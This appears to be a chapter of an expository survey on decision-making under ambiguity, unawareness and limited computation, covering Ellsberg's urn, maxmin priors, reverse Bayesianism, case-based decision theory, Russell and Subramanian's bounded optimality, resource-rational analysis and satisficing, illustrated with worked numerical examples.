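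### Whether people avoid unknown odds

Daniel Ellsberg predicted in 1961 that most people would rather bet on red than on black in the urn, and on "black or white" than on "red or white". No set of probabilities allows both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Most experiments have confirmed his prediction, and researchers call the pattern *ambiguity aversion*, but some studies find the opposite when people stand to lose money.

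Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, used decks of cards instead of an urn and varied the share of red to measure the strength of ambiguity aversion. Three successive choices narrowed down the share of red at which a participant would switch from betting on black to betting on red, and three more narrowed down the share at which the participant would switch from "black or white" to "red or white". Someone who maximises expected utility switches at the same share both times, which is 1/3 if she considers black and white equally likely. Someone who follows the Hurwicz criterion with α = 1/4 switches at 20% in the first case and at about 43% in the second.

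To earn the participants' trust, the experimenters opened the boxes of cards in front of them, counted the cards into a shuffling machine, and paid out on two of each person's 24 choices. Participants at Harvard left with an average of $22. A second version, run in London with 76 people, described the bets in different words. A third removed some choices that participants could have combined to cancel out the ambiguity, such as betting on black in one deck and on white in another with the same mixture.

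To the researchers' surprise, the assumption that people treat black and white as equally likely predicted choices much better than the alternatives did. Ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect, mainly among the London participants who were not close to ambiguity-neutral. There was little support for the pessimistic versions of the Hurwicz criterion.

Binmore and colleagues suggest that trust may be part of the explanation. Someone who suspects that the experimenter has rigged the experiment is playing against an opponent, so caution makes sense. This is plausible. They cite a study by Briony Pulford in which participants showed more ambiguity aversion after being reminded that experimenters might deceive them.

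The results do not favour Binmore's theory over Savage's, because the Hurwicz criterion with equal weights and expected utility with equal probabilities predict the same choices here. The participants also knew all the colours from the start, so the experiment does not show how people treat possibilities they have just discovered.

### Several priors over one list

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known alternative to a single prior in 1989. Their agent has a set C of probability distributions. It works out an act's expected utility under each distribution and values the act at the lowest result:

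V(act) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the sum of p(s) × u(act(s)) over all states s.

This is the *maxmin* rule. Suppose the agent's set includes every mixture of black and white in the urn, and winning is worth 1. A bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, because all 20 non-red balls may be white. "Black or white" is worth 2/3 and "red or white" is worth 1/3. These values produce the preferences Ellsberg predicted. The bet with two coins is worth 1/2, because it has the same value under every mixture.

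Drechsler argues that ambiguity aversion is rationally permissible where the evidence itself doesn't settle the probabilities, as is the case here. But maxmin, like any remedy for ambiguity, still needs a complete list of states. If someone draws a blue ball, none of the distributions in C assigns that outcome a probability.

One connection between the two problems is more promising. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) reports that Asen Kochov modelled an agent that knows its picture of the world may be incomplete, and showed that its beliefs are represented by a set of priors, which narrows as the picture becomes more precise. So having several priors can be a sign that an agent suspects it has missed something. The maxmin agent must know both the list of states and which distributions belong in the set. If it includes all of them, it will judge every act by its worst possible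 result.

### A column for "something else"

An agent that expects surprises could add a state called "something else" to its list. The list is then complete by definition, but the agent doesn't know what its acts would lead to in the new state.

Suppose the omelet cook was 90% sure of a good egg and 10% sure of a rotten one, and now sets aside 10% for something else. She scales down the other two to 81% and 9%. Let x be the utility of breaking the egg into the bowl if something else is true, and y the utility of using the saucer. With the utilities from the original table, the expected utilities are:

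- Bowl: 0.81 × 100 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.1x = 81 + 0.1x
- Saucer: 0.81 × 95 + 0.09 × 75 + 0.1y = 83.7 + 0.1y

The saucer is still better unless x is more than 27 points higher than y. If she had set aside only 1%, x would have to be more than 297 points higher, which is impossible if every consequence lies between 0 and 100. But she cannot be sure that an unknown consequence lies in that range.

Karni and Vierø (2016) model an agent who assigns a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to that consequence, even though the agent can't describe it and it may not exist. This is a reasonable way to represent someone who is wary of the unfamiliar, but it gives the cook little guidance because she still has to come up with the numbers herself.

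Some models make an assumption about the possibilities missing from the agent's list. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), a computer program that learns by trial and error sometimes reaches a state it did not know existed and adds it to the known ones, but its set of actions stays fixed. The paper assumes that, with high probability, no unknown state is more valuable than the average known state. That may suit a program that already knows the valuable states, but it would mislead one that starts among poor ones. For acts with unknown consequences, Drechsler assumes that the agent dislikes this kind of uncertainty and that keeping the status quo involves none of it. She derives a preference for the status quo from these assumptions.

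It is also unclear how an agent could know its list is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) starts with an agent that experiments to find out what causes what. This agent remains certain that the truth is among the models it is considering now, however often surprises have forced it to abandon its beliefs. The paper then adds an agent that suspects it has missed something but doesn't know what.

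Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, report that an agent of limited awareness cannot know for certain that there are propositions it has not thought of. It can still have good evidence for this from experience. A cook who has had to add a column to three of her last ten tables has reason to expect that she will have to add another. She might even be able to estimate a probability for "something else" from her record, but not what would happen to the omelet in that case.

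In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, Hammond (2026) thinks even theories of unawareness underestimate the problem. He studies "enlivened" decision trees, which grow over time in ways nobody can model accurately in full detail, and links them to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of entrepreneurship. An inventor's decision tree may gain branches that nobody could usefully describe in advance with a catch-all state.

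### Keeping the old odds

When a surprise does happen, the agent has to make room for it among its existing probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose taking probability from the old states in proportion. Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and then discovers a third state that it thinks has a probability of 0.1. The other two now share 0.9, so they get 0.54 and 0.36. The first is still one and a half times as likely as the second. In general, for any two old events E and F,

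P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F).

The name comes from running Bayes' rule backward. If the agent later learns that the third state is false, Bayes' rule divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 again.

Karni and Vierø do not start with a list of states. They start with a list of acts and a list of consequences, and define a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every act. With three acts and six consequences, the omelet problem has 6³ = 216 conceivable states. The cook considers most of them impossible, such as those in which throwing the egg away produces a six-egg omelet. There are three kinds of discovery:

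- A new consequence adds states. A seventh consequence raises the number in the omelet problem to 7³ = 343. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who could have listed shipwreck and arrival in India but not the discovery of a new continent.
- A new act splits the old states. If the cook learns that she can test an egg by floating it in water, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 states.
- A new link makes an old state possible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not suspect that one helped to spread the other.

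The third kind is impossible under ordinary Bayesian updating, since a state with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

Karni and Vierø derive their rule from conditions on preferences. One condition is that an agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds does not change when its awareness grows, and others resemble Savage's sure-thing principle. The rule often seems sensible. For example, learning that some eggs are hard-boiled gives the cook no obvious reason to change how she would bet between good and rotten. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new state should get, so she has to choose the 0.1 herself.

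*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to someone who keeps sampling objects and sometimes finds a new kind. A naturalist who catches an unknown beetle would keep the same relative odds for the species she has already seen. If she catches a familiar one, she may revise how likely the next beetle is to be new.

### When the old odds should change

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This possibility, which he had not considered, makes an ordinary friendship much more likely relative to an affair, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of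 their probabilities to stay the same.

Suppose he originally gave an affair a 4% chance (these numbers are invented). He thought there was a 50% chance of seeing something like this if they were having an affair, but only 0.5% if they were just friends. By Bayes' rule, seeing it made him about 81% sure of an affair. Once he thinks of the party, he raises the chance of seeing it if they were just friends from 0.5% to 10%, and his confidence in an affair falls to about 17%.

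*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates extending one's beliefs to new possibilities from updating them on information, two steps that often happen together. This suggests a partial defence. The man can keep his original odds of 4 to 96 and change only his view of how strongly the evidence counts. But he then has to remember what he believed before that evening and work through the evidence again, because applying the rule directly to his current beliefs gives the wrong answer.

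Anna Mahtani's counterexample does not depend on evidence in this way. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and Alice believes that the tails side of every ten-pence coin shows a lion. She gives heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. She then discovers that a few of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and gives "Stonehenge" a probability of 0.04.

| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge | Tails (lion or Stonehenge) |
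|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| Keeping the odds of heads to lion | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Keeping the odds of heads to tails | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The last row is clearly right, because a new picture does not make a fair coin more likely to land tails. But before the discovery, "tails" and "lion" were true in exactly the same states, so a rule based only on the old states cannot determine which of them should keep its odds. Alice can, because she remembers that she believed in even odds because the coin is fair between its two sides. Reverse Bayesianism therefore requires the agent to know the reasons for its probabilities as well as the probabilities.

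Other people can also raise a possibility for their own reasons. Suppose a contractor tells a government department about a kind of ground that would make a tunnel far more expensive than the department had imagined. The department should ask why the contractor mentioned it, and the answer may change its view of all the costs it had already considered. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) therefore requires the old odds to stay the same only among the types of contractor that the department cannot rule out once it is better informed. The department can then use the rule, but it has to reason about the contractor's motives first.

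### When a growing small world is good enough

An incomplete list doesn't matter if the missing items would not change the decision. Grant and Quiggin state two conditions that together guarantee this. The first is that what the agent has considered and what it has not considered contribute to its utility separately, apart from a simple interaction. If r is the utility of the part it has considered and w is the utility of the rest, its total utility must be

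r + w + k × r × w,

where k is a constant, and 1 + kr and 1 + kw must both be positive. These limits ensure that a gain in one part never becomes a loss because of what happens in the other. The second condition is that the events the agent has considered are statistically independent of those it has not. If k is zero, the first condition is enough.

One of Grant and Quiggin's examples is whether to buy flood insurance for a house in Houston. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a hurricane that would do $50,000 of damage. Suppose also that the owner's aversion to risk does not depend on her wealth, and that her utility for a total loss of L dollars is −2^(L/50,000). If she thinks only about the house, she will pay up to $6,875 for full insurance.

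She has not considered that she may also lose her job, which would cost her another $50,000. The effect on the insurance decision depends on what would cause this:

| If she could lose her job | Most she should pay for insurance |
|---|---|
| for reasons unrelated to hurricanes | $6,875 |
| whenever a hurricane strikes | about $12,050 |

In the first case, she reaches the right answer using her small world, even though it leaves out something important. In the second, she will refuse insurance at $10,000 when she should buy it, because it would pay out when she most needs the money. If she cared only about her average wealth, k would be zero and she should pay up to $5,000 in either case.

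Grant and Quiggin extend the result to an agent that becomes aware of more propositions over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, the agent will never regret an earlier decision merely because it has thought of something new, although it may regret one because of new information. Telling the agent about more possibilities would then only give it more to compute, but it may help when the conditions fail.

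Grant and Quiggin call the conditions "quite stringent", and it is hard to see how the homeowner could check them, because they concern propositions she has never considered. An adviser who knows about the job can see that her small world is inadequate, but she cannot. She might, however, learn from experience that hurricanes tend to cause several kinds of loss at once. Grant and Quiggin suggest that agents in this position may need to supplement expected utility with rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

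### Choosing by past cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler went further in their *case-based decision theory* (1995), which does without states altogether. The agent remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem q, the act chosen, and the result r. When it faces a new problem p, it gives each available act a score:

U(act) = the sum of s(p, q) × u(r) over all remembered cases in which it chose that act.

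Here s(p, q) measures how similar the old problem is to the new one. The agent chooses the act with the highest score.

Suppose a town has to hire a contractor to repair a bridge and remembers three earlier jobs:

| Past case | Similarity | Utility of the result | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams repaired another bridge | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Adams resurfaced a road | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
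| Baker repaired a footbridge | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |

Adams scores 2.8 and Baker scores 3.0, so the town hires Baker. A contractor it has never hired scores 0, so the town will try someone new if everyone it has hired has a negative score. The zero point of utility therefore acts as an aspiration level.

This theory requires much less of the agent than Savage's. The town needs only its memory, its utilities, a list of available contractors, and a measure of similarity. It does not need to list everything that could happen to the bridge, or imagine how Adams would have done on Baker's footbridge.

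The measure of similarity, however, plays much of the role that a prior plays in Savage's theory. If the town rates the similarity of resurfacing a road to repairing a bridge at 0.2 instead of 0.3, Adams scores 3.2 and gets the job. The town cannot tell from its three cases which figure is right. Similarity resembles a prior even more closely in a second version of the theory, which divides each act's score by the sum of the similarities used to calculate it. Adams then scores 2.8/1.1, or about 2.5, as if the town gave him a 73% chance of repeating his good result and a 27% chance of repeating his bad one.

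Gilboa and Schmeidler could reply that Savage's probabilities are no better grounded. According to *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, the Bayesian approach dominates economics mainly because of its axioms, and case-based decision theory also has axioms, which allow an agent's measure of similarity to be derived from its preferences. That makes the two theories more alike, but it does not help a town that has no settled view of how similar a road is to a bridge.

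People may still find similarity easier to judge than the probability of every possible state, since they can compare the materials, the size of the job and the people who did the work. But memory contains only past results. None of the town's three jobs ended in a collapse, so its scores will not reflect the risk of one, however it weighs the jobs.

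## Counting the cost of thinking

A town that chooses its contractors by looking at past cases avoids a lot of thought, but case-based decision theory gives no way to tell whether the town is thinking too little. Another week of study may be worthwhile for a motorway bridge but not for a footbridge. Several theories are attempts to settle such questions by keeping the aim of doing as well as possible and treating the agent's own limits as part of the problem.

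### Good's type II rationality

The British statistician I. J. Good called the classical ideal *type I rationality*. In 1971 he contrasted it with *type II rationality*, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as Russell and Subramanian report in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A chess player short of time may be type II rational in stopping after finding a decent move, even if a better one exists.

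Good also gave a well-known proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Suppose the omelet cook from Savage's example is 90% sure that the sixth egg is good, and can hold it up to a lamp to find out. Without the lamp, her best act is to use the saucer, which has an expected utility of 93. With the lamp, she will break a good egg into the bowl (100) and throw a rotten one away (80), which gives an expected utility of 98. So she should use the lamp if doing so lowers her utility by less than 5 points. Wheeler explains in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that, according to Bayesian lore, apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden cost of learning, which the agent can weigh against the benefit.

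The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out a problem with treating thinking as another way of acquiring information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going left has an expected utility of 10, going right has 6, and calculating which is better reduces the total by 1. An agent that calculates will go left and get 9, but it could have gone left immediately and got 10. Whatever the numbers are, the agent can take the option that the calculation would recommend and avoid the loss. On the standard theory, then, calculation that reduces utility is never the best option.

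Of course, a real agent calculates because it doesn't know which option is worth 10. If it thinks left and right are equally likely to be the better one, guessing is worth 8 and calculating is worth 9. But the expected utilities follow from the agent's own probabilities and utilities, so the agent is now uncertain about a piece of arithmetic, and logical omniscience rules this out. Type II rationality therefore needs an account of uncertainty about calculations. (*Logical induction*, a method of giving probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, is one attempt to provide it.)

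### Deciding how to decide

Suppose an agent does have sensible probabilities for the results of its calculations. It still has to decide which calculations to do. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the difficulty with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year:

1. Her options are sums of money, and she has to pick one.
2. Working out the best sum takes effort, so she should first choose a method. She could save a tenth of her income, for instance, or build a spreadsheet.
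3. Comparing the methods also takes effort, so she should first choose how to compare them.
4. That choice takes effort too, and so on without end.

The reason for adding the second step also applies to every later step. If she stops at some level, she ignores the cost of the choice she makes there, which is the mistake type II rationality was supposed to correct. But if she never stops, she doesn't reduce the cost of thinking at all.

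The higher problems can also be much harder than the original. Someone booking one of ten hotels has ten options. If she first decides which hotels to look up, in what order, and when to stop, she has 9,864,101 plans to choose from, not counting plans that depend on what she finds. Russell and Subramanian make the same point about machines: choosing which computations to run is often harder than the problem those computations are meant to solve.

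Thorstad notes that the cost of solving these problems rises rapidly with each level, while the benefit of adding levels soon diminishes. This helps to explain why people stop early. But to know when to stop in a particular case, the saver would have to estimate the costs and benefits, which takes more thought. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin describes the task as explaining what makes it rational to stop, since everybody stops somewhere.

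### Lipman's infinite hierarchy

The regress also seems to be a problem for economists who model limited rationality. They may say that people can't find the best act but then assume that people find the best *method* of choosing one. This looks inconsistent, and assuming that people find the best method of choosing a method raises the same problem again.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies by continuing the regress past all the finite levels. Lipman adds a level that builds on all of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, then another above that, in what mathematicians call a *transfinite* sequence. Lipman shows that, properly interpreted, this process produces a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. The agent must surely choose the option it perceives as best, since any further thinking it might do is already among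 the options. Lipman concludes that a model of limited rationality can assume optimal choice without being inconsistent.

Optimality in this sense depends on what the agent perceives. If saving a tenth of her income looks better to the saver than building a spreadsheet or thinking about which method to use, then it is her optimal choice, even if the amount is far too low. Lipman's result supports the consistency of economists' models, but it gives the saver no way to decide whether to trust her perceptions.

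Thorstad adds that an endless hierarchy of problems resembles a bounded agent's situation even less than the original problem did. He mainly objects to theories that use such models to call an act rational whenever it results from rational deliberation. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that they are aware of the risk of error, so they may be monitoring their own thinking well even though something irrational has happened. He proposes assessing acts, deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate separately. This avoids calling the answer rational merely because it came from a sensible method, but a person must still stop deliberating at some point.

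### From the best act to the best program

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking what a designer should build. A machine's program generates all its computations, including any about what to compute next, and the designer controls the program. So the designer should look for the best program, which can then run without first calculating whether its own methods are justified.

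Their definitions separate what an agent does from how it does it. An *agent function*, f, specifies what the agent does at each moment, given everything it has observed so far. A *program*, l, produces such a function when it runs on a machine, M, and the function includes any delay while the program computes. V is the average utility across a set of environments, **E**, weighted by each environment's probability. "Argmax" means the item that gives the highest value.

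| | Perfectly rational agent | Bounded-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**) | l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**) |
| Searches over | all agent functions | all programs that M can run |
| Time needed to think | ignored | included in V |
| Available to a real machine | usually not | always |

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian suggest that on an ordinary computer it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would run out of time and lose every tournament game. They say such a program has *calculative rationality* because it eventually returns what would have been the right answer when it started.

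A bounded-optimal chess program must exist. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs (the number has about 20 million digits), so at least one of them has the best average score against a given set of opponents. Russell and Subramanian do not identify one.

Russell and Subramanian read Good's type II rationality as concerning the best deliberation for a particular decision. It coincides with bounded optimality only if someone is designing an agent for a single decision in a single situation. The best available program for handling many situations may still choose badly in some of them, because the changes needed to fix those cases would worsen its overall performance. Russell and Subramanian compare this to the shift in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general rules.

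### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. It has several neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and the more accurate ones take longer to run. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the output of the most accurate network that has finished. It can also reject a letter.

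The best program depends on the kind of time pressure:

- If the machine knows when the next letter will arrive, it should run only the most accurate network that will finish in time.
- If each second costs a fixed amount, c, it should run only the network with the highest value of accuracy minus c times running time.
- If it doesn't know when the next letter will arrive, it may do best to run several networks in order, from the quickest to the most accurate.

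Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules, which score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A program that runs the first rule and then the second has the first answer ready after 2 seconds and the second after 7. It scores 0.2 if the deadline falls between those two times, which has a probability of 0.5, and it scores 0.5 if the deadline falls later, which has a probability of 0.3.

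| Program | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rule only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Medium rule only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fast rule, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last two programs tie, and no other combination beats them. If the fast rule scored 0.3 instead of 0.2, running it first would raise the total to 0.30, and the sequence would be better than any single rule.

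Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 networks. At six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. They took the networks' accuracies from a formula, so the 7% illustrates the theory and doesn't measure a real sorter.

To find the best sequence, the designer needs to consider only sequences that run through the networks in order of increasing quality, but 40 networks still allow about a trillion of these. Russell and Subramanian's method builds a table of the best partial sequences, which takes on the order of a million steps. The designer does this once, and the sorter can then handle any number of letters.

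### Why the definition allows a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a trivial change to the machine can alter which program is best. Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they compare algorithms, so they usually look at how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger, and ignore whether one program is always twice as fast as another.

Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

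V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**).

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, and V\* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity n. The program needs only a faster machine to match any rival in the worst case. The constant k must stay the same however complex the environment becomes, so a program that needs ever larger speedups doesn't qualify.

Giving an ordinary algorithm k times as long would have the same effect as running it on a machine k times faster. But a program under time pressure determines when it stops, and the mail sorter can't use extra time after the next letter arrives. A faster machine lets the program do more before the same deadline.

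This allowance lets a designer build a good program without knowing the deadline. The designer takes the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, and runs them in order on a machine four times as fast. Suppose a letter arrives after 6 seconds. The first four programs would take at most 15 seconds on the old machine, so they take less than 4 seconds on the new one. The new machine therefore already has an answer at least as good as any the old one could have produced in 6 seconds.

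The same argument works for other arrival times. The first deadline in the list that is long enough is at most twice the actual time, and the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than twice its length. A machine four times as fast is therefore enough. Russell and Subramanian call such a program *universal*, though in some settings it also needs a target for how good its answer should be before it stops.

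The constant k can still be very large. A program that would be excellent on a machine a thousand times faster is of little use to a post office that needs a sorter next month. Russell and Subramanian accept this and say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous.

### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists have used bounded optimality to explain how people think. In the version that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call *resource-rational analysis*, a researcher describes a task, specifies which mental programs a person could run, estimates what they cost, and compares the best of them with what people do. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, gives the basic formula:

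V(π) = U(π) − C(π).

U(π) is how well program π performs the task, C(π) measures the resources needed to run it, and V(π) is its overall value. Icard applies the approach to subjects including political polarisation and eye movements in reading.

In a simple model with invented numbers, someone choosing between two restaurants recalls past meals, and each memory has a 70% chance of pointing to the better restaurant. She picks the one that most of her memories favor. She gains 100 points for choosing correctly and loses a few points for the effort of recalling each memory.

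| Memories recalled | Chance of choosing correctly | Value if each costs 3 | Value if each costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 66.4 | 52.4 |

If she loses 3 points for each memory she recalls, she should recall three. If she loses 5 points for each, she should recall only one, even though she will then be wrong 30% of the time and may seem careless.

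However, the result depends on which programs the researcher includes. Suppose the agent can stop as soon as two memories agree. She will be right as often as with three memories, but will need only 2.42 of them on average. This program is worth 71.1 points if each memory used deducts 3 points and 66.3 if each deducts 5, more than any program in the table in either case. A researcher who left it out would wrongly conclude that relying on one memory can be optimal when the deduction is 5.

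The costs raise a similar problem. Among the programs in the table, recalling one memory is best whenever a memory costs more than 4.2 points. A researcher who sees people relying on one memory can therefore always make them look rational by assuming a high enough cost. The explanation is much more convincing if the researcher has measured the cost independently, for instance by seeing how people respond when paid to think harder.

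Simon rejected the search for optimal programs altogether. Icard reports that Simon thought the mind's solutions to hard problems tend to be somewhat arbitrary and probably don't solve any interesting optimisation problem. Other critics point out that finding the best program is often as hard as the task itself, and that people may do worse when they try to use a supposedly optimal method.

Icard replies that V(π) is a standard an observer uses to assess an agent. The agent need not know the formula or try to maximise it, and the formula may even imply that the agent should not think at all. This answers the regress well, because the agent doesn't have to do the observer's calculations. But it makes the theory less useful as advice, since the saver can't follow the instruction to use the best program without knowing which one it is. A psychologist who claims that people use the best program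 must also explain how they came to have it, and Rich and colleagues' results on evolution make that harder.

### What the designer has to know

To define a bounded-optimal program, someone has to supply a set of environments and a probability for each one. In the mail-sorting example, the designer knows how accurate each network is, how long it takes, and how the arrival times of letters vary.

This brings back much of the original dilemma. In Savage's terms, the designer's states are the possible environments and the designer's acts are the possible programs. The agent can be realistic because it no longer has to list its own states or compute its best act, but the theory now assumes an idealised designer who can list the environments and compute the best program, which may be a much larger task.

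The best reply is that a designer can learn a lot of this from examples. Russell and Subramanian consider a method that learns one network for each possible running time from a sample of letters, without assuming anything about the correct way to read a zip code. If each network's accuracy is within ε of the best the method could have chosen, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program scores within ε + 2ε_q of the bounded-optimal one. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, it loses at most 0.04.

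This result assumes that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are known, but a universal program doesn't need to know the distribution if it has a faster machine. A designer also usually has more time than the agent, and can spread the effort of finding a good program over millions of letters.

The designer still needs future letters to resemble the sample. If customers start using a new kind of address, the guarantee no longer holds, and more computing time before the machine was built would not have helped. Russell and Subramanian themselves call the assumption of an unchanging environment too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it meets later. So the reply works well for mail sorting, where examples are plentiful and the task is stable, but it is much weaker for a company entering a market that doesn't exist yet.

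### When memory is too small for the world

In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2026) applies the idea of a best program to a learner with limited memory. The world is in one of N possible states and never changes. In each period the learner guesses the state, doesn't find out whether the guess was right, and then receives a new signal. The learner's memory has only M states, so it can't store the whole history of signals. Each memory state determines a guess, and a rule specifies how each signal moves the learner from one memory state to another.

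Leung calls a world small if N/M is low and big if it is high. Size is then a relation between a world and an agent, as Simon suggested. Savage's small worlds instead come from merging the states of a fuller problem.

Suppose a doctor makes a daily guess about which of three equally likely illnesses a patient has. Each day the patient shows one symptom. The typical symptom of the true illness appears half the time, and the typical symptoms of the other two appear a quarter of the time each. With unlimited memory, the doctor would eventually become certain of the answer. With only three memory states, she could do either of the following:

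- **Consider all three illnesses.** She always guesses the illness that matches the latest symptom, and is right 50% of the time.
- **Ignore the third illness.** She uses her memory states for "confident of the first", "unsure" and "confident of the second". When she is confident, she rarely lets a contrary symptom change her mind. If the patient has one of the first two illnesses, she can be right almost 80% of the time in the long run. If the patient has the third, she is always wrong.

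Ignoring the third illness gives an average accuracy of almost 2/3 × 80%, or 53%. This is slightly better than considering all three, because the extra memory state lets the doctor accumulate evidence. In Leung's general formulas for this example, a patient with an illness is *I* times as likely to show its typical symptom as a patient with another illness. A doctor who considers all three illnesses is right *I*/(*I* + 2) of the time, while the accuracy of one who ignores the third approaches (2/3) × *I*²/(1 + *I*²). Ignoring the third is better when *I* is below 3 and worse when it is above 3, because clear symptoms make a long memory less important.

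This example compares only two rules, but Leung proves a more general result. For any number of states above two, and any memory with at least that many memory states, there are problems in which every near-optimal rule ignores a state or almost never guesses it. For any given problem, though, ignoring any state is a mistake once the memory is large enough. As memory grows, the best rule's performance approaches that of a learner who remembers everything.

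A state is a good candidate to ignore if it is improbable, unimportant, or hard to distinguish from another state. Two people who ignore different states may disagree forever, even if they see the same evidence. Leung suggests that ignoring states can look like familiar biases. For example, a person who ignores the possibility that he is bad at his job will keep blaming his team's failures on his colleagues. In experiments that Leung cites, people make fewer mistakes of this kind when the task is simpler, which supports a connection between complexity and bias. But people who get confused by hard problems would show the same pattern.

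Leung's model also assumes that every available act is the best one in some state. This excludes safe acts that matter in real decisions, such as breaking Savage's egg into a saucer first, which is best only for a cook who is unsure whether the egg is rotten. A learner who could choose a safe act might have less reason to ignore a state.

The model doesn't cover unawareness either, because whoever designs the doctor's rule must know all three illnesses and how often each produces each symptom. The designer also has to find the rule before the first patient arrives, and Leung notes that finding the best one is generally intractable with more than two states.

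## Simple rules in large worlds

Some psychologists argue that in a large world a crude rule can give better results than a calculation that uses everything the agent knows, even when the calculation takes no time, effort or money. Good's theorem about free information, taken alone, implies that an agent should ignore information only to save those resources. These psychologists think people should judge a rule by its results, not by whether it is optimal in a model.

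### Settling for good enough

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain in *Homo Heuristicus* that Simon also used the word *satisficing* for one particular rule. Someone who meets options one at a time sets an *aspiration level*, takes the first option that reaches it, and stops looking. The level can stay fixed or change with experience.

In Simon's example, a seller has four days to sell a house. Suppose he sets a minimum of $16,000 on the first day, lowers it by $1,000 each day, and accepts any offer on the fourth. He can follow this rule without assigning a probability to any offer. If the offers on the first three days are $14,200, $14,900 and $14,600, he refuses the first two and sells on the third day.

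The table compares his average price with that of a seller who uses the minimums calculated earlier, which assume offers of up to $20,000. In the last column, no offer exceeds $16,000.

| Rule | Offers from $10,000 to $20,000 | Offers from $10,000 to $16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated minimums | $17,417 | $13,417 |
| Start at $16,000, come down $1,000 a day | $17,310 | $13,972 |
| Start at $19,000, come down $1,000 a day | $16,926 | $13,000 |

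A seller who follows the calculation earns $107 more than one who uses the better satisficing rule in the world the calculation was made for, but $555 less in the other world. A satisficer who starts at $19,000 does worst in both worlds, so he needs at least a rough idea of what houses sell for. A seller who knew that offers stopped at $16,000 could redo the calculation and average about $14,450.

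### Tin cans and flight controls

The psychologists Brighton and Gigerenzer compare two design problems. A manufacturer wants to pack 12 ounces of soup using as little tin as possible. Solid geometry gives the answer (for a plain cylinder, a can as tall as it is wide), and the manufacturer can safely claim that no other design uses less tin. An aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system can't make such a claim, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

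The aircraft manufacturer could still calculate the best system for a mathematical model of the aircraft. But the proof that it is optimal holds only within the model. If the real air behaves differently, the proof gives no reason to expect that system to remain the best, and one that ranked second in the model might cope better with ice on the wings. Brighton and Gigerenzer call the danger of applying small-world methods to large worlds "Savage's problem".

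This argument is correct, but it is weaker than it may sound. It removes the reason to assume the optimal system is best without giving a reason to prefer any other. A system that is optimal in a good model may perform very well in the air, and a simple one may crash, so the manufacturer has to test them.

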